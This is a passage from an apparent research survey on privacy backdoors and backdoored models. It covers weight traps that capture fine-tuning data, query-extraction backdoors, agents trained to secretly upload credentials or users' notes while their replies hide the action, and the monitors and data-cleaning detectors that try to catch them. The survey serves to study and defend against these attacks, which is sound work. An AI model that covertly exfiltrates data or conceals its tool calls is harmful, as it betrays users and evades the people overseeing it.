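This works only if a single input has changed the trap. If two inputs do so, the division gives a weighted average of them, and after thousands of updates it would give a useless blur. The trap therefore has to shut after its first capture. Once it has captured $\hat{x}$, it computes the following for any new input $x$, before negative values become zero:

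$$w \cdot x + b - \eta g\,(\hat{x} \cdot x + 1)$$

The attacker keeps all inputs between 0 and 1, so the bracketed expression is never less than 1. If $g$ is positive and large enough, the subtracted term outweighs the other terms for every $x$. The unit then outputs zero for the rest of training, and the stored example stays intact.

The attacker makes $g$ large by connecting the trap to the model's output through a very large weight, but the sign of $g$ depends on chance. A victim who fine-tunes a classifier usually adds a new final layer with random starting weights. When the trap fires, its amplified signal outweighs everything else, and the model predicts the class with the largest random weight for that signal. If that class is wrong, a stronger signal increases the error, so $g$ is positive and the trap shuts. If it is right, a stronger signal reduces the error, so $g$ is negative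 and training opens the trap wider. With $C$ classes, the prediction is right with probability $1/C$, so the trap shuts with probability $1 - 1/C$, which is 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand.

With 64 traps and ten classes, the attacker can expect $64 \times (1 - 1/10) = 57.6$ captures. (The paper describes $1 - 1/C$ as the chance of failure in one sentence, but uses it as the chance of success in its formula for expected captures.) The estimate of 57.6 assumes well-calibrated traps, meaning that at least one input sets off each trap but two inputs in the same batch rarely set off the same one. For $D$ training examples in batches of $B$, the share of inputs that can set off a trap should be above $1/D$ and far below $1/B$. With 10,000 pictures in batches of 64, Feng and Tramèr chose 0.1%, so about ten pictures could set off each trap. The acceptable range is wide, and a similar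 public dataset should be enough to calibrate the traps within it.

### What the traps recovered

The first test used a small network with 64 traps, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. Most of the recovered pictures were indistinguishable from the originals. Some traps caught a blend of two pictures, and others failed to shut and held nothing recognisable.

Traps are harder to build in transformers, the type of network behind most current models. Transformers take in pictures as patches and text as tokens, so a simple trap would catch a word from one sentence and a word from another. Feng and Tramèr built groups of traps, one for each position, that fire together on the same input. They recovered recognisable greyscale photographs from an image transformer. They also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to sort 5,452 questions by type, and recovered questions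 almost word for word, sometimes with stray words at the end. Across the tasks they recovered dozens of examples, a small part of each dataset.

To make room for the traps, the researchers removed a third of the image transformer's layers and about 40% of its internal features. Its accuracy on a set of photographs in 101 classes fell from 95.0% to 82.6%, and an owner who compared it with the original model would probably notice. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could recover the lost accuracy by starting with a larger model, but they did not demonstrate this. Traps that fail to shut can also stop a transformer from working normally. To reduce that risk, the researchers used fewer traps than there were classes. They reported only runs in which the model still worked, reasoning that a victim whose training failed would try again.

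The abstract's "guaranteed success" therefore depends on certain conditions. The victim has to fine-tune every weight, and the researchers left methods that train only a few weights to future work. The simple division also requires plain gradient descent. Many developers use optimisers that rescale each weight's change separately, so the ratio of the changes would no longer equal the input. An attacker without access to the weights can do much less. Feng and Tramèr recovered a picture from the small network with fewer than 10,000 queries, but only by feeding it arbitrary numbers that no ordinary image service would accept.

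### One record and the privacy budget

For membership inference, the attacker needs only to query the fine-tuned model. Before release, Feng and Tramèr set up a unit that responds strongly to the target record and to nothing else, so the weights attached to it change only if the victim trains on that record. The attacker queries the model with the record before release and again after fine-tuning, and a large change in the scores means that the record was in the fine-tuning data. In principle this test is always correct, but the attacker must already have a copy of the record.

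Differential privacy is the standard mathematical defence against this kind of inference. A training procedure $M$ satisfies it, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

When $\varepsilon$, often called the privacy budget, is small, one record can hardly change the probability of any result. The parameter $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how far each example can move the weights and adds random noise to every update.

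Ignoring $\delta$, a record can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely when $\varepsilon = 1$ and almost 3,000 times as likely when $\varepsilon = 8$, which is a very weak guarantee. Developers have accepted such loose privacy budgets because the proof assumes an unusually bad case, in which some weight moves only when the target record is present and the attacker sees every update. A real attacker usually sees only the final model, so actual leakage seemed likely to be far below the limit.

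A backdoor can make differentially private training leak much of what its privacy budget, $\varepsilon$, allows. Feng and Tramèr built models in which the target record changed a chosen weight and the other records did not, then calculated how much an attacker could learn from the final model. For budgets between 1 and 8, the leakage was 64% to 73% of the budget. At $\varepsilon = 8$, that is an effective value of about 5.8, enough to make some results more than 300 times as likely when the record is present. They conclude that budgets above 8, which at least one production system has used, are unsafe when the developer cannot trust the source of the model.

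The leakage stayed within the proven limit in every case, so the attack does not break differential privacy. But it removes the gap between actual leakage and that limit, which developers had been relying on. The figures come from a calculation rather than from repeated attacks, and they apply to a small image network with its lower layers frozen. A tight privacy budget still protected the record in that network, but it reduced test accuracy to 36% at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 42% at $\varepsilon = 3$.

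### Checking a list of names

In another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) designed a membership attack that does not change the network's structure and covers hundreds of records at once. The attacker has a list of target records and wants to know which of them the victim used for fine-tuning.

Wen and colleagues prepared the model so that fine-tuning would widen the difference in error that ordinary membership inference relies on. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, they raised the error on the target records. Fine-tuning then lowered it sharply for the records the victim used and left it high for the rest. This worked poorly in language models, so there they made the model memorise the target records instead. Fine-tuning reinforced the records in the victim's data, while the model began to forget the others. In both cases they also trained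 on ordinary data to keep the model useful.

The table gives the share of the victim's fine-tuning records that the attacker correctly identified, with the threshold set so that the attacker wrongly flagged 1% of the records the victim had not used.

| Model and data | Untampered model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CLIP, CIFAR-100 photographs | 5.9% | 16.4% |
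| CLIP, ImageNet photographs | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| GPT-Neo, invented personal details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-Neo, records from a public privacy dataset | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| ClinicalBERT, invented patients among real medical notes | 2.4% | 93.3% |

If 500 of the 1,000 names on a list were in the victim's data, an attacker with the results in the fifth row would correctly identify about 437 of them and wrongly flag 5 of the other 500. With an untampered model, the attacker would find about 25. The attack also exposed about 66% of records that were not on the list but came from the same source.

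The language results probably overstate how well the attack works. The main tests used a GPT-Neo model with only 125 million weights, and each planted record appeared ten times in the victim's data, which makes it easier to memorise. The tampering was hard to notice, though. After fine-tuning, the tampered CLIP model classified ImageNet pictures with 74.8% accuracy, against 75.0% for the clean one, and the tampered and clean GPT-Neo models predicted ordinary text equally well.

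Some common ways of saving computing power happened to weaken the attack. LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, cut the rate from 87.4% to 32.6%. Combining LoRA with low-precision arithmetic cut it to between 4.9% and 6.5%. Both made the model somewhat worse at predicting text. When the victim fine-tuned normally but ran the finished model at very low precision, the rate was 15.0%, and quality again suffered. Showing customers only the five most likely next words, as some services do, still left the rate at 44.8%. Wen and colleagues describe the effect of longer fine-tuning inconsistently, but report that the attack remained strong after 20,000 steps.

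Differential privacy limits this attack by definition. At a 1% false positive rate, a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ caps the attacker's true positive rate at about 2.7%, while $\varepsilon = 8$ sets no useful cap, since 1% multiplied by $e^8 \approx 3{,}000$ is far more than 100%. These figures assume that a record appears only once in the data, and a record that appears ten times needs a budget one-tenth as large for the same protection.

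Wen and colleagues also recommend that model developers publish checksums, short codes that change if anybody alters the model file. A checksum would expose a tampered copy of a well-known model, but not a backdoor planted by the original provider.

### Recovering the questions in a company's dataset

In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a more ambitious attacker, who wants to recover the text of the private dataset but has no list of candidate records and can only send messages to the finished chatbot. (This team is different from Zhang, Rando and colleagues, who studied poisoned pre-training.)

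Such a dataset pairs queries, the questions or instructions a user might type, with good answers. The attack recovers only the queries. The researchers argue that the queries are the valuable part, because anyone who has them can get answers from another model or from paid experts.

Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating verbatim a user query from its training data that begins with a given word. This training uses only the attacker's own data. After the victim fine-tunes the model, the same instruction makes it repeat the victim's queries, which the attacker has never seen. Unlike most backdoors, whose payload the attacker fixes in advance, this one gets its payload from the victim's fine-tuning data.

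The attack depends on a fine-tuning setting that many developers never think about. The software can compute the loss on the answers alone or on the queries as well. Several popular toolkits, including Hugging Face's TRL, include the queries by default, so the model also learns to predict users' questions. Normally a customer can't get at this knowledge, because a hosted chatbot lets them write the user's part of the conversation and returns only the assistant's. The backdoor makes the model write user queries in its reply when it receives a secret instruction. In one example, the researchers compared the words that followed this instruction with the words that the model expected in real queries. The KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical, was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

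Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested four models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned them on 5,000 general instructions or 5,000 examples that included financial questions. Almost none of these queries appeared in the attacker's data. In the practical setting, the attacker did not know how the private queries began, so they tried common opening words from public datasets and collected 2,000 outputs for each. Of the general queries, 88.5% began with one of the 50 most common words, as did 96.4% of the financial ones. In the best case, the attacker recovered about 3,800 of the 5,000 queries (76.3%) word for word.

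In the ideal setting, the attacker knew every opening word and how many private queries began with it, and extracted 94.9% of the queries from the largest model. This took 200 outputs per private query, or a million in all, which a service that monitors for unusual traffic might detect.

With the 7-billion-weight Qwen model and the general dataset, the same secret instruction recovered 9.1% of the queries from an untampered model and 39.6% from a backdoored one. For the 32-billion-weight model, an average of 18.7% of each output matched the beginning of a real query without the backdoor, and 49.2% with it. Larger models generally leaked more. The backdoor did no visible damage to general ability, and the 7-billion-weight model scored 71.3% on a broad test of knowledge with or without it.

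The attacker can't be sure which outputs are genuine. Many were partly or wholly invented, and trying more opening words added more false queries than real ones. Memorised queries tend to come up more often than invented ones, but repetition doesn't prove that a query is real. The attacker also has to know which chatbots were built on the tampered model. Many developers name their base model. To identify the other chatbots, the researchers planted a second, ordinary backdoor that acts as a hidden signature. After fine-tuning, it still produced the expected reply in 99% of attempts on one model and 81% on another.

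The highest figures should be treated with caution, partly because both datasets used as private data were public, so the models may have seen similar text before. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies theft through poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data, tested the Zhang team's backdoor on the same finance collection for comparison. It suggests that extraction scores on such general instructions may be high because the instructions are easy to make up or because models already know similar ones. The untampered baseline accounts for some of this, but it doesn't show whether the backdoor would work as well on text unlike anything public.

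Zhang, Sun and colleagues also report success on mathematics problems, which are less like the attacker's data. However, all 16 figures in the table for these problems are identical to those for the finance data, which looks like a copying error. Better evidence comes from a separate test on mathematics problems, in which an average of 50.9% of each output matched a real query.

### Four defences against query theft

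The simplest defence is to compute the loss on the answers only. Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested this, but they present it in an appendix as evidence of how the attack works and do not list it as a defence. With the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the average match fell from 29.8% to 5.2%, below the 13.4% for an untampered model trained in the usual way. The abstract's claim that no defence was satisfactory is therefore too pessimistic about this attack. However, the test covered only one model and one dataset, and the researchers did not report whether the change affected the quality of the chatbot's answers.

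The defence also protects only part of the data. A model trained to write medical letters still learns from the letters, and an attacker might build a similar backdoor to extract answers instead of queries. The defence also would not stop Feng and Tramèr's traps, which capture an input even though the loss depends only on the label.

Differential privacy stopped the theft almost completely, but the model lost most of its ability to solve mathematics problems. The researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,000 such problems. Without protection, it solved 14.0% of the test problems. With a privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 4$, it solved 1.2%, and the average match with real queries fell from 50.9% to 0.9%. Training also took about one and a half times as much memory and time. Even $\varepsilon = 100$, which guarantees almost no privacy, cut the match to 1.3%, and the model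 solved 4.6% of the problems.

This is compatible with Feng and Tramèr's warning about loose budgets because the two attacks need the model to learn different things. To repeat a whole sentence, a model has to learn many words in order, and a little noise is enough to prevent that. A membership trap needs only one clear change in weights that the attacker designed for the purpose. A developer who saw that $\varepsilon = 100$ stopped text extraction could wrongly conclude that it also protected people from membership inference. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, so the loss of accuracy may be smaller with other tasks or more careful tuning.

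Each extra pass over the private data during fine-tuning helps the model memorise it. The extracted text therefore generally matched real queries more closely with more passes, though the improvement levelled off after seven or eight. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, training on clean data gradually weakened the German-switching backdoor. LoRA, which had considerably weakened Wen and colleagues' attack, made little difference to this attack in the Qwen model and only a modest one in Llama.

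A developer can also ask the model to repeat its training queries and see whether it does so unusually well. The researchers tried this with an instruction worded differently from the attacker's. The backdoored model gave up 26.7% of the queries and an untampered one 4.6%, a gap that should raise suspicion. Then they trained another model with a meaningless secret phrase in place of a natural instruction. The same probe recovered 6.2% from that model, hardly more than from the untampered one, while the attacker's own phrase still recovered 35.9%. Unusual recall is a good reason to reject a model, but ordinary recall is only weak evidence that it is clean. (Scanners that use memorisation to find a hidden trigger work differently and look for traces of the attacker's data.)

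### When the training code is the problem

An attacker who controls the victim's training code, as in the 2017 work, can decide exactly what the model will store. In *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks*, Luzon, Amit and colleagues (2024) tamper with the code so that it trains the model on a hidden task alongside its normal one. The hidden task is to output a particular piece of training data whenever the input contains that piece's index number in coded form. The attacker later collects the pieces by querying the model with each coded number in turn.

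This works even in an image classifier, which isn't meant to output pictures. A classifier with 100 classes returns 100 scores, which the hidden task uses as the brightness values of a patch of 10 by 10 pixels. A small colour photograph from CIFAR-100 takes 27 such patches, nine for each of the three colours. Numbers outside the stored range produce noise, so the attacker can tell where the real data ends and has some assurance that the pictures are genuine, whereas Zhang, Sun and colleagues' attacker has no such check.

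An image transformer stored 5,000 CIFAR-100 photographs with a similarity to the originals of 0.915, where 1 is perfect. Its accuracy at its intended task was 62.2%, against 71.4% without the backdoor, a drop that an owner might well notice. An older type of network could store only a few hundred pictures before they degraded badly. The most worrying result came from a model that outlines regions in brain scans, whose normal output is the size of a picture. It stored its entire training set of about 3,000 scans, and its performance fell by only 4.2%.

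The results for text were mixed. Luzon and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, a language model with 783 million weights, using altered training code that filled 30% of every batch with examples for the hidden task. When the model stored 10,000 programming examples, GPT-4o judged that 96% of the recovered programs did the same thing as the originals. When it stored 5,000 general instructions, only 27% of the recovered texts were nearly perfect.

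Luzon and colleagues say that an attacker could achieve the same result by poisoning the data, but their experiments used altered code. An outsider who can only add examples can't attach index numbers to private records they have never seen, so the attack mainly suits insiders or attackers who can tamper with the software.

As a defence, the researchers propose measuring how disordered the model's inputs and outputs are. The more visible of their two image triggers looks nothing like a photograph, and an input filter caught it almost every time. The subtler one got past that filter but was detectable from the outputs, because the scores for a patch of pixels don't resemble the scores for a class. For language models, they suggest removing random-looking strings from prompts, though they expect attackers to develop less obvious triggers. Returning only the winning label would also leave an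 attacker with almost nothing to reconstruct the data from. Differential privacy is less helpful because whoever controls the training code can switch it off.

More recent work has continued along both routes. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) builds a privacy backdoor for language models that several parties fine-tune together. *Secret Stealing Attacks* uses code, specifically the custom program files that many publishers ship with their weights and that users often run without reading. According to the paper, attacks that guess how a text begins are almost useless against passwords, access keys and phone numbers, because these are rare, look random and seldom follow a predictable phrase. Code that runs during training can search for such strings directly and make sure the model stores them. Refusing to run a publisher's code would block this route, but it would not stop traps or backdoors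 in the weights themselves.

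## Experiments with agents that leak user data or take hidden actions

An agent's language model runs inside a program that gives it the user's request and a list of tools. The model responds with either a message or a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool's name and inputs. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final reply.

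The payload of a backdoor in such a model can be an action. In the two-branch formula, the output $y$ becomes a pair $(a, r)$, where $a$ is the list of tool calls and $r$ is the reply that the user reads. An attacker can train the model so that the trigger changes $a$ but leaves $r$ unchanged. Someone who judges the agent only by its replies will not notice the backdoor, even if the trigger appears every day.

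Unlike privacy backdoors, which expose fine-tuning records, a backdoored agent can steal data that was never in any training set, such as the user's emails or passwords, because it can read them through its tools. Differential privacy in training therefore does not protect this data.

### An agent that sends away its notes on the user

Many agents keep notes about their users between conversations, including names, locations, contact details and earlier questions. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* describes Back-Reveal, an attack that steals these notes. The attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as an assistant for people in a particular field. When a question contains certain ordinary words from that field, the model reads the notes through its memory tool and sends them to the attacker's server in a web request that looks like a search. People in the field use these trigger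 words anyway, so the attacker doesn't need to slip a secret phrase into the conversation.

The researchers tested three open models, with 7, 12 and 20 billion weights, on questions from livestreamers, people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. They invented all the user data and ran the tools in an isolated environment. An attack counted as successful if the model read the notes and then sent a request to the attacker's address. Success rates ranged from 94.3% to 98.8%, and scores on a general conversation test fell by only 0.9%.

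On 5,000 questions without the trigger, the false trigger rate was about 1% for one-word triggers and at most 0.3% for longer ones. But these questions came from a general collection of instructions, so the low rates show little about how precisely the backdoor responds to its trigger. Questions about dementia care that lacked the trigger words would have been a harder test.

The researchers also tried filters that companies place between a search tool and a model. Some drop less relevant results, while others look for malicious instructions in the returned text. None could stop the theft, because the notes leave in the outgoing request, which these filters don't check. They could only block the server's replies, which the attacker uses to steer the agent into asking for more personal details. They blocked most of the crude replies but let through more than 80% of those the researchers had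 designed to get past them.

According to the paper, an attacker could collect about 7.8 of ten personal details in five turns of conversation. The researchers calculated this from the rates above, assuming a user who answers every question. If each turn has only a one-in-four chance of keeping the attack going, their estimate falls to 0.8. However, the formula printed in the paper gives about 5 to 6.5 details for the fully cooperative user, rather than 7.8, depending on which filter's rate is used.

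### A hidden upload beside the right command

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents to steal passwords and access keys while doing their work correctly. They generated about 9,500 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands, and made two versions of each. One version has a date before 2026 in the system message, the background information the program supplies before the user's request. The other has a date in 2026 and one extra command, which uploads the user's credentials to an internet address. The assistant's replies are the same in both.

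A benign program therefore supplies the trigger automatically. *Sleeper Agents* also used the stated year as a trigger, but for harmful text. Here, every user of the published model would set off the backdoor once the year arrived.

The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on 3,181 of these pairs. They then tested the models on 1,000 requests from other conversations with each kind of date. The poisoned models attempted the upload on at least 99.6% of requests with a 2026 date and at most 0.6% of those with an earlier date. In 95% to 97% of the attacks, the models also issued the command the user needed. Control models trained only on the clean versions never attempted the upload.

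No reply mentioned the upload when the models always chose the most likely next token, and fewer than 0.4% did at more random settings. The original models, shown the same upload in a conversation, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The poisoned models must therefore have learned not to mention it during fine-tuning, although nothing in the training objective rewarded this. They were fine-tuned on replies written for conversations in which no upload took place. The researchers searched the replies for text specific to the payload, so they could have missed a vague reference to "a backup".

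Performance tests did not reveal the backdoors either. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored within 0.6 points of the original. The 4-billion-parameter models scored about 6 points lower, but the clean control lost 7.2 points, so ordinary fine-tuning can explain the drop. *BackdoorAgent* (2026), a benchmark of backdoors in agents that work in several steps, likewise found that good performance on clean tasks does not imply robustness.

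### How much poison an agent needs

Souly and colleagues had left open whether their finding that backdoors require a near-constant number of poisoned examples also holds for agents. To test this, Pallakonda's team trained 161 versions of the smaller model on 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They considered the backdoor installed if the model attempted the upload on at least 90% of triggered requests. No model with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when nearly half of its training data was poisoned, and success became common only at around 1,000.

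That is far more than the 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German. This fits the suspicion that complex payloads need more poisoned examples, but the models and training settings also differed.

In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, the backdoor took hold in none of the 18 runs with the smallest shares of poisoned examples and in all four with the largest, and the rate mostly rose in between. These results are less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share does not. Chance also had a large effect. Four models trained on the same 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, with different random seeds, had attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their training losses were almost identical, so a company that unknowingly trained on such data could not tell from the loss whether the backdoor had taken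 hold.

The clean examples kept the backdoor hidden. Of the 36 backdoored models with at least as many clean as poisoned examples, 31 attempted the upload on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 models stayed within that 2% limit. The typical backdoored model trained on just 795 clean examples attempted the upload on 94% of ordinary requests, which anyone watching its commands would soon notice.

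### Checking each call before it runs

Even if the agent's reply hides the upload, the upload must appear as a tool call before it can do harm. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks every call. A small classifier first takes about 4 milliseconds to rate the call as safe, doubtful or critical. If the rating is critical, a language model then uses the conversation to assess whether the user's request justifies the call.

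The test of the monitor covered 6,826 legitimate calls and 3,181 malicious ones. The classifier alone caught every malicious call but wrongly flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. With a language model of 2 billion weights added, the monitor still caught every malicious call, and the false positive rate fell to 1.73%. The average delay was about half a second per call. A smaller language model missed two uploads that the classifier had already flagged.

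The classifier caught all 3,181 malicious calls, but they were all the same command in different conversations. Although the classifier hadn't seen that command in training, which is encouraging, the test doesn't show how many other payloads it would catch. At a false positive rate of 1.73%, it would also raise three or four false alarms a day for an agent that makes 200 legitimate calls daily.

The second method requires a copy of the model but not the trigger. The tester runs ordinary requests at a high temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common, and checks whether the payload appears. At the highest temperature, the poisoned models produced it on 2% to 4% of requests, while the clean controls never did in 12,000 attempts at high temperatures. The researchers also tried to strengthen the attack with reinforcement learning, which made the payload appear less often in these tests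 but did not eliminate it.

The researchers recognised the payload because they had written it. They suggest that a defender could use their classifier instead, but it wrongly flags 16% of legitimate calls, which would hide a signal of 2% to 4%. Even the full monitor has a false positive rate close to 2%, the lower end of that range.

A third method compares the suspect model's weights with those of the model it started from. The largest shift in any group of weights was 2.2 times as great in the poisoned 4-billion-parameter model as in its clean control, and 1.5 times as great in the 8-billion-parameter one. To make this comparison, the defender has to train a clean control with the suspect model's recipe, which the publisher may have misstated. Four benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and safety did not reliably separate poisoned models from clean ones.

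### Comparing actions with and without a cue

If a tester suspects a particular cue $T$, they can give the agent the same request $x$ with and without it and compare the distributions of its actions, $p_\theta(a \mid x)$ and $p_\theta(a \mid x, T)$. In the SilentCall models, the two distributions differ on almost every request when $T$ is a date in 2026. The replies describe the same legitimate work in both cases, so a tester who read only the replies would miss the difference in actions.

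The tester has to guess the cue but doesn't need to know the payload, because any extra call that the cue can't explain is suspicious. Some kinds of cue have few candidates. Trying each of the next ten years takes ten runs per request, whereas trying every possible secret phrase is impractical. The tester should repeat each comparison, because agents vary from one run to the next and a new date can change a command for legitimate reasons. The tests should run in an isolated copy of the system with fake credentials, since the payload may execute.

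The test copy also has to offer the same tools as the real system. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (*Kerkoporta*, 2026) built a backdoor for coding agents that worked only when the program offered one particular tool. The attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials with a 4-billion-weight model and 95.0% with a 9-billion-weight model when that tool was available, but never without it, even though the trigger phrase was present.

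Pallakonda and colleagues used paired requests to measure a backdoor whose cue they already knew. They propose a search that varies the date, the tools and the temperature, but leave building it to future work. It is therefore not known how often such comparisons would find an unknown cue.

### Limits that work on a hidden backdoor

To steal private data through an agent, an attacker needs the agent to read the data and then send it out. Blocking either step prevents the theft, whatever the trigger was and even if nobody knows the model has a backdoor. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* recommends letting agents contact only approved addresses and requiring special permission before an agent that has read private notes can send a request elsewhere. The researchers tested neither measure and call approved lists impractical for general-purpose assistants, which need to reach sites that nobody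 has listed in advance. A list is more realistic for an agent with a narrow job, such as answering questions from a company's own documents.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026), from the software security company JFrog, is the most direct test of whether limiting an agent's tools and network access stops a backdoor. The backdoored 8-billion-parameter model did nothing harmful without a command line and leaked nothing when offline. A firewall stopped the leak only if it also restricted domain name lookups to an approved list.

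The approved list also has to name individual storage accounts. SilentCall's payload sends credentials to a widely used cloud storage service, so a rule that approved the whole service would let the upload through.

Tool permissions limit other kinds of damage in the same way. One of Syros and colleagues' payloads deletes the files the agent is working on, which an agent with read-only access can't do. But a coding agent needs to change files to be useful, and no permission setting will stop it from writing bad code into a file it is supposed to edit.

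### From small open models to commercial agents

Syros and colleagues came closest to a commercial setting by running their backdoored models inside Claude Code and Codex, the coding programs of Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as Pi, an open-source program. The poisoned training examples came from Claude Code, where the attack succeeded in 97% of trials with the smaller model and 91% with the larger. It succeeded in 74% and 77% of trials in Pi, and in 37% and 63% in Codex, which expects commands in a different form.

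The programs in this test were commercial, but the models inside them were small open ones that the researchers had poisoned. The results show that these programs can carry out a harmful call from a bad model, not that Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models have backdoors. In all four studies, the attacker trains and publishes the model. An attacker targeting a commercial developer's model would usually have to get poisoned examples into its training data, and the backdoor would have to survive everything the developer did afterwards. In Syros and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor was almost unchanged after up to 22 steps of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, but a commercial developer would train for much longer.

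High success rates may also depend on familiar tasks. When Syros and colleagues used one poisoned example for every four clean ones, their attacks succeeded at least 86% of the time on tasks like those in training, but only 33% to 63% of the time in unfamiliar code repositories. Doubling the number of poisoned examples raised the success rate in unfamiliar repositories to between 84% and 95%. SilentCall's test requests came from the same generator as its training data, so its success rate of over 99% might not hold in real work.

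The evidence applies most directly to a company that downloads a fine-tuned open model and lets it run commands without approval. A person who has to approve each command has a chance to refuse the harmful one. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to stop checking after a long run of correct results, but they did not test this on people.

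## Tests of detection in training data and during use

Checking an agent's tool calls catches a payload just before it does harm. A defender can also look for a backdoor earlier, by searching the training data for poisoned examples, testing inputs for triggers, or examining the model's activations while it processes a prompt. The detectors built for this look for signs that the model computed its output in an unusual way, so they don't need to know the trigger.

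### Sorting the training data

A person can see that a picture of a stop sign with a sticker on it is wrongly labeled "speed limit", but nobody can check millions of pictures by eye. In 2018, two teams used a trained model's activations to sort its training data.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called activation clustering. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, runs every training example through it and records the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output. For each label, the defender then compresses the activations to ten numbers per example and divides the examples into two clusters. The model labels a real speed limit sign by its usual features, but it gives the poisoned sign the same label because that sign looks like a stop sign with a sticker, so the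 poisoned sign's activations should fall in a different cluster.

The program makes two clusters even when the data is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether either is suspicious. The most reliable check was to train a new model without one cluster and use it to classify the examples left out. If the new model classifies most of the left-out "speed limit" signs as stop signs, they are probably poisoned. Another check, which takes less computation, is to compare the sizes of the clusters, since clean classes tend to split more evenly. But one clean class of digits split 30 to 70, almost the same as a poisoned class of warning signs, which split 29 to 71.

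With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, clustering the network's activations sorted 99.97% of the examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs or on film reviews, where a made-up signature marked the poisoned examples. It also worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 to create a class with more natural variety. However, they poisoned a large share of a class in these tests, between 10% and 33%. Attacks that need only a few poisoned examples would be a harder test.

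Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also group activations by label, but they give each example a score. Let $R(x_i)$ be the list of activations for example $i$, and $\hat R$ the average over all examples with the same label. The defender subtracts $\hat R$ from each list and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's top right singular vector, $v$, is the direction along which the examples vary most. The score is the squared distance from the average in that direction:

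$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Poisoned examples that all differ from the rest in the same way shift $v$ towards that difference and get high scores. Suppose that, along $v$, the clean examples lie between −1 and 1 with an average of 0, and the 5% that are poisoned lie at 10. The overall average is 0.5, so the poisoned examples score 90.25 and the clean ones at most 2.25. The defender chooses an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, removes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring examples from each class, and trains a new model on the rest.

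The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled pictures, each with a small mark that was sometimes a single pixel. In the hardest of their main tests, 57 of 250 poisoned pictures escaped removal, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a model trained on clean data. A defender can therefore stop the attack without finding every poisoned example, as long as too few remain to plant the backdoor.

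This method cleans a dataset without establishing whether anyone poisoned it. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, at most 250 of them poisoned. Removing them hardly affected accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it could matter more where clean examples are scarce.

Tran and colleagues also prove a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let $p$ be the poisoned share of a class, $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ the average activations of the clean and poisoned examples. It is enough that

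$$\lVert \mu_c - \mu_p \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{p}$$

The guarantee requires the averages to be about 7.7 standard deviations apart at $p = 10\%$, and about 24.5 at 1%. The researchers did not try to find the smallest constant that works, so the method may succeed at shorter distances. But the required distance grows as the attacker poisons less data, and an attack can succeed with little poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which re-examines the method for models that process code, reports a 100% attack success rate with only 1% of the training data poisoned.

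### Poison that fits its label

Both methods did well against poisoned examples with false labels, whose activations still resemble those of their true class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned pictures that resemble the target class and carry its label. The researchers limited the detector to that class, which contained 100 poisoned pictures, and let it flag 135. It found none of the 100 for most pairs of classes, and almost half in the best case. Flagging 135 pictures at random would have caught roughly 15.

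Later tests of clustering also give mixed results. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that activations separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as one changed pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture. Tran's team removed nearly all the poisoned pictures in similar attacks, so how the groups are separated may matter as much as the trigger. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tried clustering on triggers that nobody planted but that work on ordinary models. Sets containing triggered pictures scored no higher than clean sets, and many clean sets looked more suspicious. These results fit Abbasi and colleagues' judgement that older data-cleaning tools work best against a fixed patch.

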